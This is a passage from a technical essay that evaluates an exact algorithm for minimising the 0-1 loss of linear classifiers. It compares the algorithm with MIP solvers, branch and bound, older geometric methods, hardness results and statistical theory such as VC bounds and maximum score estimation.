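| 20 | 3 | 3 |

The minimum is one error, with the threshold at 2 or at 3. A threshold at 2 has to move up slightly because the point there is negative, and a threshold at 3 has to move down because the point there is positive. Both end up between 2 and 3, so they give the same labelling. The search doesn't determine where in that interval the threshold should go. For predictions on new data, He and colleagues chose the hyperplane with the widest margin among those that give the best labelling, which here puts the threshold at 2.5.

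The 2023 version used the SVM's error count to discard hyperplanes early. It computed each hyperplane as soon as it had D points and updated that hyperplane's error count as it read the rest. Since this count can only rise, the program dropped any hyperplane whose count exceeded the SVM's. Without the final l for the dropped hyperplanes, it could not use the reversal formula and had to run once for each orientation. The pseudocode in the 2026 paper needs only one run but tests every combination. The SVM and the sorting may help it find a good hyperplane early, but they do not reduce the number it checks.

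He and Little also extend the method to curved boundaries. With two features, a quadratic boundary is the set of points where a weighted sum of x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², plus a constant, equals zero. It is therefore a hyperplane in the five-dimensional space of those terms, and five data points determine it. On four artificial data sets of 100 points each, the exact quadratic classifiers made 9, 16, 17 and 16 errors on the training data, compared with 17, 26, 21 and 22 for an SVM with a quadratic boundary. The theorem for this case assumes that the original points are in general position, but the proof also requires the five-dimensional points to be in general position. Six points on a circle meet the first condition, since no three are on a line, but not the second, since a circle is a quadratic curve and so all six lie on one hyperplane in five dimensions.

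### When too many points share a hyperplane

Real data often violate the general-position assumption, and the error count can then be wrong. Suppose one feature has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, with the classes no, no, yes and yes. A threshold at 1 passes through both middle cases. Counting both as correct gives zero errors, but the true minimum is one, because no classifier can give different answers to two cases with the same feature value. The reversal formula also fails, giving 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 errors when only the two outer cases are off the boundary and can be wrong.

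Removing repeated cases does not solve the problem. In the hospital example, patients 4, 7 and 8 all take two medicines, so the line x₂ = 2 passes through all three. If the rule predicts a return above this line and boundary points count as correct, patient 3 is the only error, which matches the true minimum of 1. But patient 4, who did not return, is between patients 7 and 8, who did. No tilt of the line can classify all three correctly, so any real classifier near it makes at least two errors. A program that counts every boundary point as correct could therefore report the right minimum but return a rule that does not achieve it.

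Yes-or-no features can cause much larger miscounts. Suppose a hospital records the age of 100 patients and whether they live alone. Fifty live alone, and five of the other fifty returned. A line through two patients of different ages who live alone passes through all fifty who do. If the program counts all the patients on the line as correct, it finds only the five errors among the others, however hard the patients who live alone are to classify. To be exact, the program would have to solve a smaller classification problem among the points on the hyperplane.

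Three of the data sets that He and colleagues used in 2023 have fewer rows in the 2026 paper. The next table gives the number of rows and ICE's training errors in each version. The 2026 error counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Data set | Rows, 2023 | Errors, 2023 | Rows, 2026 | Errors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 306 | 66 | 283 | 65 |
| Caesarian | 80 | 18 | 72 | 14 |
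| Cryotherapy | 90 | 4 | 89 | 4 |
| Voicepath | 704 | 19 | 704 | 19 |

He and Little give no reason for the change. A natural explanation would be that they removed cases with identical features, which the theorem does not allow. If some of those cases had opposite labels, the 2023 counts may have been too low. Removing them also changes the problem, because any rule must get one of two patients wrong when their records are identical and their outcomes differ, and deleting one patient hides that error.

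### Solvers and branch and bound

Another approach is to write the task as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver. Each data point n gets an error variable eₙ, which is 0 or 1. The solver chooses the weights, the constant and the error variables to

minimise e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N, subject to lₙ·sₙ ≥ 1 − M·eₙ for every n,

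where lₙ and sₙ are the label and score of point n, and M is a large fixed number. If eₙ is 0, the point must be on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. If eₙ is 1, the right-hand side is so low that the constraint no longer matters. Requiring a margin of 1 excludes no labelling, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes no prediction.

If M is too small, the constraints can exclude the best rule. On the seven points, a score with margins of at least 1 at both 2 and 3 reaches at least 35 at the stray negative, so the constraints allow the best rule only if M is at least 36. With M = 10, they rule out every classifier with one or two errors, and the solver would certify three errors as the minimum. A very large M is safe in principle but slows the search. Solvers usually begin by letting the error variables take fractional values, which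 gives a lower limit on the minimum number of errors. With all the weights at zero, setting every eₙ to 1/M satisfies the constraints, so this limit is at most N/M. For 300 points and M = 1,000, it is at most 0.3, which hardly narrows the search.

The MIP has advantages over ICE. It does not require the data to be in general position. If two identical cases have opposite labels, at least one error variable must be 1. An analyst can also add requirements, such as whole-number weights or a limit on the number of features. *The Warmack-Gonzalez algorithm for linear two-category multivariable optimal discriminant analysis* (1994) describes a MIP as the usual way to state the problem.

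Nguyen and Sanner wrote a branch-and-bound search for the 0-1 loss. It takes the points one at a time and explores both the case where the classifier gets the point right and the case where it gets it wrong. An SVM supplies the first solution. The search starts with the points furthest from the SVM's boundary, whose predictions are least likely to change, and tries the SVM's prediction first. It abandons a branch once the branch has at least as many errors as the best solution found so far.

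The search can also deduce some predictions from earlier ones. If a linear classifier predicts the same class for several points, it must predict that class for every point in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. Suppose the hospital already has a rule with one error, and the search begins with patients 1 and 3. If a classifier is right about both, it must be wrong about patient 8, who is halfway between them. Every branch therefore has at least one error, so no rule can do better and the search can stop after considering three of the eight patients. Few real data sets allow such a short proof, and in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with N.

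He and Little object that Nguyen and Sanner did not formally prove their methods correct. For branch and bound this is a modest gap, since each point is classified either correctly or incorrectly and the search skips only branches that can't improve on the best result so far. The objection is stronger against Nguyen and Sanner's other exact method, which checks the hyperplanes through D points, starting near the SVM's boundary, because they illustrated the idea with a drawing but did not prove it. They also suggested giving all D boundary points the most frequent class, because the loss would be insignificant with many data points. That is reasonable in practice, but the resulting rule may make more errors than the minimum.

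### Was ICE the first?

He and Little describe ICE as, to the best of their knowledge, the first standalone algorithm (one that doesn't rely on a general-purpose solver) for this problem with rigorously proven guarantees. That claim is hard to defend given the older literature.

A prediction is right when its margin is positive, so minimising the 0-1 loss means satisfying as many of the inequalities l·s > 0 as possible. Warmack and Gonzalez (1973), in *An Algorithm for the Optimal Solution of Linear Inequalities*, presented an algorithm for this task and applied it to pattern recognition. They based it on two theorems of their own and showed that it takes fewer steps than an exhaustive search. Clark and Gonzalez (1981), in *Optimal Solution of Linear Inequalities with Applications to Pattern Recognition*, presented another algorithm, which they described as finding the linear rule that misclassifies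 the fewest patterns.

Computational geometers study the same problem in a different form. They colour the positive cases red and the negative ones blue, then look for the halfspace with the largest surplus of red points over blue. A classifier that predicts positive inside that halfspace misclassifies the red points outside it and the blue points inside it, so its errors equal the total number of red points minus the surplus. In the hospital example, the region above x₁ + x₂ = 5 contains three of the four patients who returned and none of the others, so the surplus is 3 and the rule makes 4 − 3 = 1 error. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use this equivalence and attribute exact algorithms that run in time of order N^D to work that began with Dobkin and Eppstein (1993), in *Computing the discrepancy*.

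Dobkin and Eppstein were mainly interested in how well a sample of points represents a continuous shape, which matters in computer graphics. Soon afterwards, Dobkin, Gunopulos and Maass explicitly linked this work to classification. Their *Computing the Maximum Bichromatic Discrepancy* (1994) gave algorithms for halfspaces, among other shapes, and named computational learning theory as an application. *The Maximum Discrepancy of Simple Geometric Ranges* (1994) notes that such algorithms solve machine learning's problem of "minimizing disagreement", which is the same as minimizing the 0-1 loss. He and Little cite none of this work from 1973 to 1994. The premise that a computer can find the best linear classifier when there are few features therefore has older and broader support than their paper suggests.

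ICE is also slower in theory than the geometric algorithms, by a factor of about N, because it recounts the errors for every hyperplane. He and Little contribute a method that is easy to implement and an explanation of how the number of hyperplanes through D points relates to Cover's count. ICE uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can test many hyperplanes at once. Their current program runs partly in parallel, and they expect a version designed for graphics processors to be much faster.

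## How the cost of exact search grows

Faster hardware makes exact search practical for only slightly larger problems, because the number of hyperplanes rises steeply with the number of features. The next table gives the number of hyperplanes for 1,000 data points and the estimated time to search them. The estimates are extrapolated from He and Little's reported time for ICE, 1.2 seconds for 150 points with three features, and account for checking each hyperplane against every point.

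| Features (D) | Hyperplanes through D of 1,000 points | Time at ICE's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 170 million | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 8 trillion | nearly 4 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 120 billion years |

The real times would be somewhat longer with many features, because solving for each hyperplane takes more work. Going from five features to six multiplies the number of hyperplanes by about 166, and going from five to seven multiplies it by about 24,000. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle six features in the time that five take now, but not seven. ICE would also run out of memory, because forming its groups of five from 1,000 points would require holding about 41 billion groups of four.

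### Polynomial and NP-hard at once

ICE's running time is on the order of N^(D+1) because the program checks roughly N^D hyperplanes against N points each. With three features this is N⁴, so doubling the data multiplies the time by 16. This growth is polynomial because the exponent stays at 4 as the data set grows.

NP-hardness concerns a wider family of problems, in which the number of features, and therefore the exponent, can grow along with the data. Going from 20 points with 10 features to 40 points with 20 features raises the number of hyperplanes to check from 184,756 to about 138 billion.

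NP-hardness does not by itself show that the exponent on N must be as large as D. An algorithm that took 2^D × N steps would also be exponential in the number of features, yet it would need only about a million steps for 1,000 points with ten features. Ruling out such an algorithm requires a more precise argument.

### Measured running times

He and Little timed ICE on artificial data with one to four features, without using the SVM's error count as a starting bound. They used up to 60,000 points with one feature and up to 200 with four. If the running time is proportional to N^(D+1), where N is the number of points and D the number of features, it appears as a straight line with slope D + 1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. The measured slopes were 2.0, 3.1, 4.1 and 4.9, close to the predicted 2, 3, 4 and 5.

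ICE's 1.2 seconds is compared with an estimated 10 billion seconds, or 317 years, for Nguyen and Sanner's branch-and-bound search. The estimate extends a line fitted to the search's times on smaller problems. That line assumes exponential growth, which is the worst case for branch and bound, but the actual time depends heavily on the data. The comparison also leaves out Nguyen and Sanner's other exact method, which checks the same hyperplanes as ICE. There are only 551,300 of them at this size, so such a problem could already be solved exactly before ICE.

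He and Little also tried a MIP with GLPK, a free solver, and a three-hour limit. It was faster than branch and bound on small problems but did not finish on larger ones. Commercial solvers are generally much stronger, and two other groups have tested them on losses closely related to the 0-1 loss.

Santana, Serrano and colleagues (2022) used the commercial solver CPLEX in *Support Vector Machines with the Hard-Margin Loss*. Their loss counts a point as an error if it is misclassified or lies inside the margin, and their objective also rewards a wide margin. They added constraints called combinatorial Benders' cuts. Each cut requires at least one error in a group of points that no permitted classifier can get right together, such as patients 1, 3 and 8 in the hospital example. With a limit of ten minutes per run, the program solved 488 of 875 runs, compared with 371 for an earlier method without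 the cuts. The next table covers the runs on artificial data, which had two, five or ten features.

| Data points | Solved without cuts (of 150) | Solved with cuts (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 149 | 148 |
| 100 | 68 | 110 |
| 200 | 5 | 56 |
| 500 | 0 | 22 |

Here too, the program with the cuts solved fewer runs as the number of features grew: 169 of 200 with two features, 99 with five and 68 with ten.

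In *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) ran another commercial solver, Gurobi, on a laptop for up to ten minutes per problem. They searched for the widest margin under a cap on the number of errors. For 100 points with ten features and moderate noise, Gurobi found solutions to 43 problems and proved 42 of them optimal, usually within a few minutes. With heavier noise it proved only 3 of 30 optimal, and with 50 features none. Nearly separable data took seconds. With 200 points or more, Gurobi never finished, whatever the noise. Santana and colleagues did solve some problems of that size, which suggests that the formulation matters as well as the solver.

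Checking every hyperplane through ten of 100 points would take ICE about 290 days at its reported speed. A MIP solver can skip most of that work when the classes overlap only a little, which makes it the better exact method for such problems, but no one can tell in advance whether it will finish.

When a solver runs out of time, it still reports a gap, which is the largest improvement it has not ruled out, as a share of its best solution's value. Choi and colleagues derived a convex relaxation that avoids the large constant M and so gives tighter limits on some problems. With 50 features and heavy noise, its average gaps were between 21% and 44% after less than a second, while Gurobi's were between 78% and 85% after ten minutes. With ten features, the relaxation did much worse than Gurobi. The gap in these tests applies to the width of the margin under a fixed cap on errors, so it does not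 measure how many errors a better rule might avoid.

### Why a much faster algorithm is unlikely

Munteanu and colleagues link classification to an older problem, affine degeneracy testing. Given N points with D coordinates each, the task is to decide whether any D + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. In a plane, the task is to decide whether any three points lie on one line. Known algorithms take time on the order of N^D. According to the affine degeneracy conjecture, no algorithm can lower that exponent by any fixed amount.

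The link comes from replacing each point with two copies a tiny distance apart, a red one shifted to the right and a blue one shifted to the left, and looking for the line that best separates red from blue. A line that passes through the gap between two copies can classify both correctly, while a line that misses the gap has both on the same side and gets one wrong. A line can always pass through two gaps, but it can pass through three only if the three original points lie on a line.

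Among the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3), the first three are on a line. That line passes through three gaps, so the best classifier of the eight copies makes one error. If (2, 2) is moved to (2, 3), no three points are on a line, and the minimum rises to two errors. Finding the lowest 0-1 loss therefore also determines whether three of the points are on a line. The proof uses whole-number coordinates, so points that are not on a common hyperplane are off by at least a known amount. The gaps can then be made so small that no hyperplane passes through all the gaps of such points.

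An exact classifier that ran substantially faster than N^D would disprove the conjecture. If the conjecture holds, the hypothetical algorithm with 2^D × N steps is impossible, and ICE, which takes N^(D+1) steps, can be sped up by only about a factor of N. The older geometric algorithms already run in about N^D steps.

The conjecture is unproven, but Munteanu and colleagues prove the bound without it for algorithms that use the data only to test which side of a hyperplane a point lies on, as nearly all known methods do. They also derive a weaker bound, with roughly half the exponent, from a separate conjecture about finding k whole numbers that add up to zero. All these results describe growth for a fixed number of features and ignore constant factors, so they don't predict the running time on a particular data set.

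Accepting a few extra errors helps with large data sets but not with many features. Suppose a classifier may make up to εN more errors than the best one. The best known algorithm reads the data once and then takes time on the order of (1/ε)^D, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same conjecture implies that no algorithm can do much better, because once ε is below 1/N, the tolerance is less than one error and the task is exact again. With a tolerance of 1% and three features, (1/ε)^D is a million, far below the N^D of 10¹⁸ for exact search on a million cases. With ten features, (1/ε)^D rises to 10²⁰. Munteanu and colleagues add that the exact optimum may be unnecessary, since an error rate measured on a sample predicts the rate on new cases only up to some ε anyway.

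In the hard examples, however, even the best linear classifier does hardly better than guessing. With 1,000 coloured copies and three features, it makes 496 or 497 errors. Nobody would use a linear classifier on such data, and the bounds don't show how hard the problem is when one works well. If a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly with a wide margin, simple methods find one in a number of steps that depends on the width of the margin and not on D. For overlapping classes with a margin, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the running time needed to come within a constant factor of the best error rate.

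Some kinds of noise are also easier to handle. Munteanu and colleagues mention Massart noise, in which each label has its own chance of being flipped, but that chance stays below a fixed limit under one half. Some algorithms for that case run in time polynomial in both D and 1/ε. The bounds don't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^(1/ε) steps times a polynomial in D, either. Such an algorithm could be useful with a tolerance of 10%, where 2^(1/ε) is 1,024, but with a tolerance of 1% that factor is about 10³⁰.

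A low error rate alone does not make the search tractable when the number of features is unlimited. Munteanu and colleagues cite a theorem by Guruswami and Raghavendra showing that even if some linear classifier gets 99% of the labels right, finding one that gets 51% right is NP-hard. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that such NP-hardness results apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier, although other hardness assumptions suggest that the problem is also hard for algorithms that can return any kind of rule. Anyone who wants a weighted sum that people can read needs a linear classifier, so the NP-hardness results still apply to them.

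### Searching without a proof

For larger problems, researchers lower the 0-1 loss as far as they can without proving that they have reached the minimum. Nguyen and Sanner replaced the jump in the loss with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(Km)), where m is the margin and K sets the sharpness. A point on the wrong side with a margin of −0.1 has a loss of 0.55 when K is 2, 0.88 when K is 20, and almost exactly 1 when K is 200. With a low K, the total loss is smooth and has few local minima, but it only roughly approximates the error count. Raising K makes the approximation closer but creates more local minima where the search can get stuck.

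Their method therefore starts from an SVM, with K = 2, and raises K tenfold at each stage, starting each stage from the previous solution. Within a stage, it follows the slope down to a local minimum, then tries larger changes to one weight at a time and resumes the descent if any helps. The method took 0.4 to 4.3 seconds on seven real data sets. The next table compares its training errors on four of them with those of an SVM and of branch and bound stopped after 300 seconds.

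| Data set | Cases | Features | SVM | Smoothed loss | Branch and bound, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 10 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Cmc | 1,473 | 9 | 464 | 418 | 459 |

The smoothed loss always improved on the SVM, but on the Breast and Heart data it missed better classifiers that branch and bound found. The difference was much larger on the Sonar data with 10% noise added, where the smoothed loss stopped at 13 errors and branch and bound found a classifier with 2. On the Liver data the smoothed loss did better, but these results don't show whether 89 errors is the minimum.

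Coordinate descent works on the error count more directly. The version in *EZPlanes* starts with random weights, changes one at a time, and looks for the best constant after each change. Because small steps often leave the count unchanged, the method adds the distances of the misclassified points from the hyperplane to the objective. When it gets stuck, it moves every weight up or down by 0.01 and starts again. Over 37 data sets, the average training error was 14.6% for a single search, 11.7% for an earlier coordinate-descent method, and 8.3% for the version with repeated restarts. All three look for the linear classifier with the fewest errors, so the differences come from how they search.

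Such methods get stuck because the 0-1 loss has so many local minima. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) studies an SVM that combines the 0-1 loss with a preference for wide margins. Each local solution is the widest-margin separator of some subset of the data that a hyperplane can separate. In the seven-point example, with negatives at 0, 1, 2 and 20 and positives at 3, 4 and 5, the positives and the negative at 20 form one such subset. Its widest-margin threshold is 12.5, with positive predictions below. That rule misclassifies the points at 0, 1 and 2, and no small change improves it, although a threshold of 2.5 with positive predictions above makes only one error.

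A heuristic by He and Little runs ICE on samples of the data. It shuffles the data, divides them into small blocks and fits an exact classifier to each. It keeps the blocks whose classifiers have the lowest 0-1 loss, merges their points, and repeats until the remaining points, called a coreset, are few enough for a final exact run. They used it on 51,433 cases with three features and on 1,941 cases with 27. The final run is exact only for the coreset, so the result is not guaranteed to be optimal for the full data.

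With many features, finding an exact solution on the coreset means very little. Forty points with 27 features give 12 billion hyperplanes, about as many as ICE could check in two hours. But by Cover's formula, linear classifiers can produce more than 99% of all possible labellings of those 40 points. A coreset small enough for ICE would therefore almost always allow a perfect fit, and an ordinary SVM could find one too.

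Newer methods mostly refine the same ideas. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), on training language models from people's choices, uses an S-shaped curve whose sharpness changes during training. The usual logistic loss would have reproduced the standard method that the estimator is meant to improve on. Other methods split the problem into easier parts and solve them in turn. *Support Vector Machine Classifier via L0/1 Soft-Margin Loss* (2019) looks for points that satisfy a stationarity condition, and *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) reviews similar algorithms for other bounded losses.

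A certificate of optimality helps researchers decide what to try next. If a linear classifier makes 89 errors and nobody knows the minimum, the search may have missed a better straight boundary, or there may be none. Only in the second case would a more complex model be needed to reduce the errors. Santana and colleagues make a similar point, that optimal solutions let researchers judge a model without confusing its faults with those of the training algorithm. The certificate would not change the classifier's predictions. A heuristic may well have found the best rule already, and a hospital could use that rule with the same results.

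### Which data sets are within reach

He and Little solved six real data sets exactly. The smallest search involved about 250,000 hyperplanes, for 704 cases with two features, and the largest involved 2.6 billion, for 502 cases with four features. The data set with the most features had six, but only 89 cases. Enumeration is therefore practical for about a thousand cases with three features, a few hundred with four, and fewer than a hundred with six. MIP solvers can handle ten or more features with about 100 cases, and sometimes several hundred cases, if the classes don't overlap much.

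These limits don't apply to separable data. An SVM made no errors on the original Sonar data, which has 208 cases and 60 features, so it was globally optimal. When N cases are in general position and have at least N − 1 features, a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling. Finding an exact linear classifier for a study with 5,000 features and 300 patients would therefore take almost no computation, but a linear classifier would fit random labels just as well.

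Exact minimisation of the 0-1 loss is far from feasible with thousands of features and enough cases to rule out a perfect fit. The difficulty comes from the loss as well as the number of features. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports certified solutions for linear regression with 16,000 candidate features in 151 seconds, on artificial data and with at most ten features in the model. This regression has a convex loss, so the only hard choice is which features to use. With the 0-1 loss, the solver must also choose which cases to misclassify. A researcher with thousands of features would have to pick a handful before starting an exact search, and the certificate of optimality would cover only classifiers restricted to those features.

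## Why fewer training errors may not mean fewer errors on new data

The third premise of the argument is that the exact classifier's advantage holds on new data. He and Little base it on a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. If all cases come independently from the same source, then with high probability

E_test ≤ E_train + O(√(log(N/(D + 1)) / (N/(D + 1)))).

Here E_train is a linear classifier's error rate on the training data, and E_test is its error rate on new cases. The last term allows for luck in the sample. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

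### What the bound guarantees

The number D + 1 is the VC dimension of linear classifiers with D features. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, define the VC dimension of a class of models as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A line can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can't label any set of four points in all 16 ways, so lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. In general, Cover's formula gives all 2^(D + 1) labellings for D + 1 points in general position, but two fewer than all for D + 2 points.

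A class that can produce any labelling of the training data can fit even random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence of accuracy on new cases. The allowance therefore shrinks only as N grows relative to the VC dimension. The next table compares the allowance (without its constant) with ICE's training advantage over logistic regression on four of He and Little's data sets, both in percentage points.

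| Data set | N | D | Allowance | ICE's training advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 283 | 3 | 25 | 3.9 |
| Caesarian | 72 | 5 | 46 | 7.0 |
| Cryotherapy | 89 | 6 | 45 | 5.6 |
| Voicepath | 704 | 2 | 15 | 0.7 |

The allowance is more than six times the advantage on every data set. With three features, the allowance doesn't fall to four points until there are about 21,500 cases, which is far more than ICE can search. It is still about three points with 51,433 cases.

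On the Haberman data, ICE's exact classifier has a training error rate of 23%, and logistic regression has one of 27%. The theorem adds the same allowance, 25 percentage points, for every linear classifier, so the ceilings on their test error rates are 48% and 52%. The exact classifier always has the lowest ceiling in its class, but the theorem would still be true if it made 40% errors on new patients and logistic regression made 30%. An upper limit on error therefore doesn't support He and Little's claim that when a linear classifier is accurate enough, no other model can outperform the exact one.

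The theorem does give the exact classifier a guarantee that logistic regression lacks. The allowance works in both directions, so a rule's training error rate is also unlikely to exceed its true error rate by more than the allowance, a. Compare the exact classifier with the linear classifier that would do best on new cases:

E_test(exact) ≤ E_train(exact) + a ≤ E_train(best) + a ≤ E_test(best) + 2a.

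The middle step holds because no linear classifier makes fewer training errors than the exact one. The value of a shrinks to zero as N grows, so the exact classifier's error rate approaches that of the best linear classifier, whatever the data look like. Constructions by Ben-David and by Long and Servedio showed that logistic regression's error rate can stay well above that of the best linear classifier, however large N becomes.

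Hanneke and colleagues describe a stronger result. A classifier that minimises training errors has an error rate within order √((D + 1)/N) of the best in its class, and no method can improve on that order for the hardest data. An analyst who knows nothing about the source of the data therefore has a good reason to minimise training errors.

The result is less favourable when the best error rate, τ, is small. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for some classes of models, any method that must return a member of the class does worse by a factor of about √ln(1/τ), which is 1.5 when τ is 10% and 2.1 when it is 1%. They built those classes for the proof, so the result doesn't show that the same is true of linear classifiers. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, presented a method that attains the best possible order at every τ. Its guarantee contains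 a constant of 200 million, so with three features and τ at 10%, it would take more than 10²⁰ cases to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best. The method also generally returns something other than a linear classifier, so it can't replace a rule that people can read.

### How exact the search needs to be

The remark by Munteanu and colleagues that the exact optimum may be unnecessary rests on the same theory. An analyst needs about (D + log(1/δ))/ε² cases to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that every linear classifier's training error rate is within ε of its true error rate. For three features, an ε of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 60,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. With 283 cases, ε is about 15 points. A rule that makes three more training errors than the minimum would have an upper bound on its true error rate only about one point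 higher.

*Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (Huang, 2026) reaches a similar result for large samples. Its theory of the linear classifier with the fewest training errors also applies to any classifier whose training error rate exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks faster than N^(−2/3), where N is the number of training cases. The number of extra errors can therefore grow with N, as long as it grows more slowly than N^(1/3), which is 10 for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. Using an exact search to remove the last few errors then doesn't change how fast the classifier approaches the best one.

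This is a good argument against putting effort into a proof of optimality, but a weaker one against reducing errors. If logistic regression makes 11 more errors than necessary on 283 cases, its boundary may be badly placed. The allowance also exaggerates the uncertainty in comparing two particular rules, because it covers all linear classifiers at once. Suppose the exact rule and logistic regression disagree on 31 of the 283 cases, and the exact rule is right on 21 of them. For two rules fixed in advance, chance variation in the difference would be about √31, or between five and six errors, so a lead of 11 would be fairly strong evidence that the exact rule is better. But ICE chose its rule, out of about 7.5 million possible labellings, because it did well on these same cases, so some of the lead is probably luck, and only new cases can show how much.

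### Why counting errors gives imprecise weights

Econometricians have studied the same classifier since 1975, when Charles Manski proposed it for explaining yes-or-no choices. They call it the maximum score estimator because it maximises the number of correct predictions. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error in its weights shrinks at the rate N^(−1/3), where N is the number of training examples, and *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) calls it arguably the most prominent econometric example of that rate. If its model is right, logistic regression reaches N^(−1/2), so it needs four times as much data to halve the typical error in its weights, while maximum score needs eight times as much.

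The slow rate comes from the jump in the 0-1 loss. Suppose patients have a risk score x, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and a patient with score x returns to hospital with probability 0.5 + x. The best rule predicts a return for scores above 0 and is wrong for 25% of patients. Raising the threshold to 0.1 changes the predictions only for patients with scores between 0 and 0.1, 10% of the total. On average 55% of them return, so the higher threshold misclassifies 55% of this group, while the best rule misclassifies 45%. This makes the overall error rate one percentage point higher.

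Among 1,000 patients, about 100 fall in that interval, and the wrong threshold makes about 10 more errors on average than the best one. But chance variation in the difference is also about 10, so the wrong threshold makes fewer errors in roughly one sample in six. With 8,000 patients, the same happens at a threshold of 0.05, where the expected difference and the chance variation are both about 20. In general, a threshold at a distance d from the best one makes about Nd² extra errors, with a chance variation of about √(Nd). The two are equal when d is N^(−1/3). *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (2007) gives the same rate for a threshold on one feature that minimises training errors.

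With a smooth loss, moving the boundary by d changes the loss on every case roughly in proportion to d. The expected increase in total loss is still of order Nd², but chance variation is now of order d√N, which is much smaller than for the error count when d is small. The two are equal when d is about N^(−1/2). Logistic regression therefore also uses the outcomes of patients far from the boundary to estimate the probability curve, whereas the error count uses those patients only to rule out distant boundaries.

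Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, compared maximum score with logistic regression on simulated data with two correlated features and outcomes that followed the logistic model. They measured the angle between each method's weights and the true ones. With normally distributed features, the typical error over 10,000 samples of 250 cases was 21° for maximum score and 12° for logistic regression. With 1,000 cases the errors fell to 14° and 6°, so logistic regression came closer to the true weights with 250 cases than maximum score did with 1,000. The same was true for two other feature distributions with heavier tails.

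The simulation favours logistic regression because the data followed its model exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that logistic regression can keep the fast rate under weaker conditions. The best boundary must be straight, the probability of a positive must depend only on the score that defines that boundary, and the features must have a suitable distribution, such as a multivariate normal. The probability curve need not be logistic. Many real features, such as counts of hospital admissions, are far from normal, and a single outlying group of cases can also violate the conditions.

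When the conditions fail, logistic regression usually still converges at the fast rate, but possibly to the wrong boundary. In that case, more data make its weights more stable but don't correct them. Maximum score converges to the best linear boundary more slowly. Huang's version of the theory doesn't require the best possible boundary to be straight, but it does require the best linear classifier to be unique and the data to be smoothly distributed around its boundary.

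Which method does better therefore depends on sample size. Suppose the boundary that logistic regression converges to has an error rate one percentage point above that of the best line, and the exact classifier's excess error rate is N^(−2/3), ignoring constants. The exact classifier then catches up at about 1,000 cases. If the logistic boundary is only a tenth of a point worse than the best line, catching up takes more than 30,000 cases. The statistical advantage of exact fitting thus grows with N, but the search is practical only for small N.

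Liu and colleagues cite Joel Horowitz's 1992 result that, under maximum score's weak assumptions, no method can guarantee a convergence rate faster than N^(−s/(2s+1)), where s measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. The exponent is −1/3 for s = 1 and −2/5 for s = 2. Horowitz also proposed a smoothed version of maximum score that converges faster than the exact count when the probabilities are smooth enough. Nguyen and Sanner used a smooth S-shaped loss because it was easier to minimise, but some smoothing can also make the boundary more accurate.

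### Good predictions from poor weights

The excess error rate shrinks faster than the error in the weights. In the risk-score example, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 halves its distance from the best threshold but cuts the excess error rate from 1 percentage point to 0.25. The excess is proportional to the square of the distance because a closer threshold puts fewer patients on the wrong side, and those patients' outcomes are closer to 50-50. An error of order N^(−1/3) in the weights therefore leads to an excess error rate of order N^(−2/3), and an error of order N^(−1/2) leads to one of order 1/N.

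| | Exact, N = 1,000 | Logistic, N = 1,000 | Exact, N = 1 million | Logistic, N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Excess error rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

These figures leave out constants and assume that the logistic model is right. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a boundary 14° from the true one classifies about 4.5% of new cases differently, but raises the error rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, from a minimum of about 29%. At 6° the increase is about 0.04 percentage points. Both increases are too small to matter much for prediction, but a 14° error can reverse the order of two similar weights, which matters to someone who wants to know whether admissions matter more than medicines. The standard bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data, is the usual way to estimate this uncertainty,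 but it is invalid for maximum score.

The overall error rate can also stay nearly the same while the kinds of error change a lot. With the threshold at 0, the rule misses 25% of the patients who return and raises a false alarm for 25% of those who don't. At 0.1, it misses 36% and raises a false alarm for 16%, although the overall error rate rises only from 25% to 26%. The increase in missed patients would be serious for a hospital that cares most about that kind of error.

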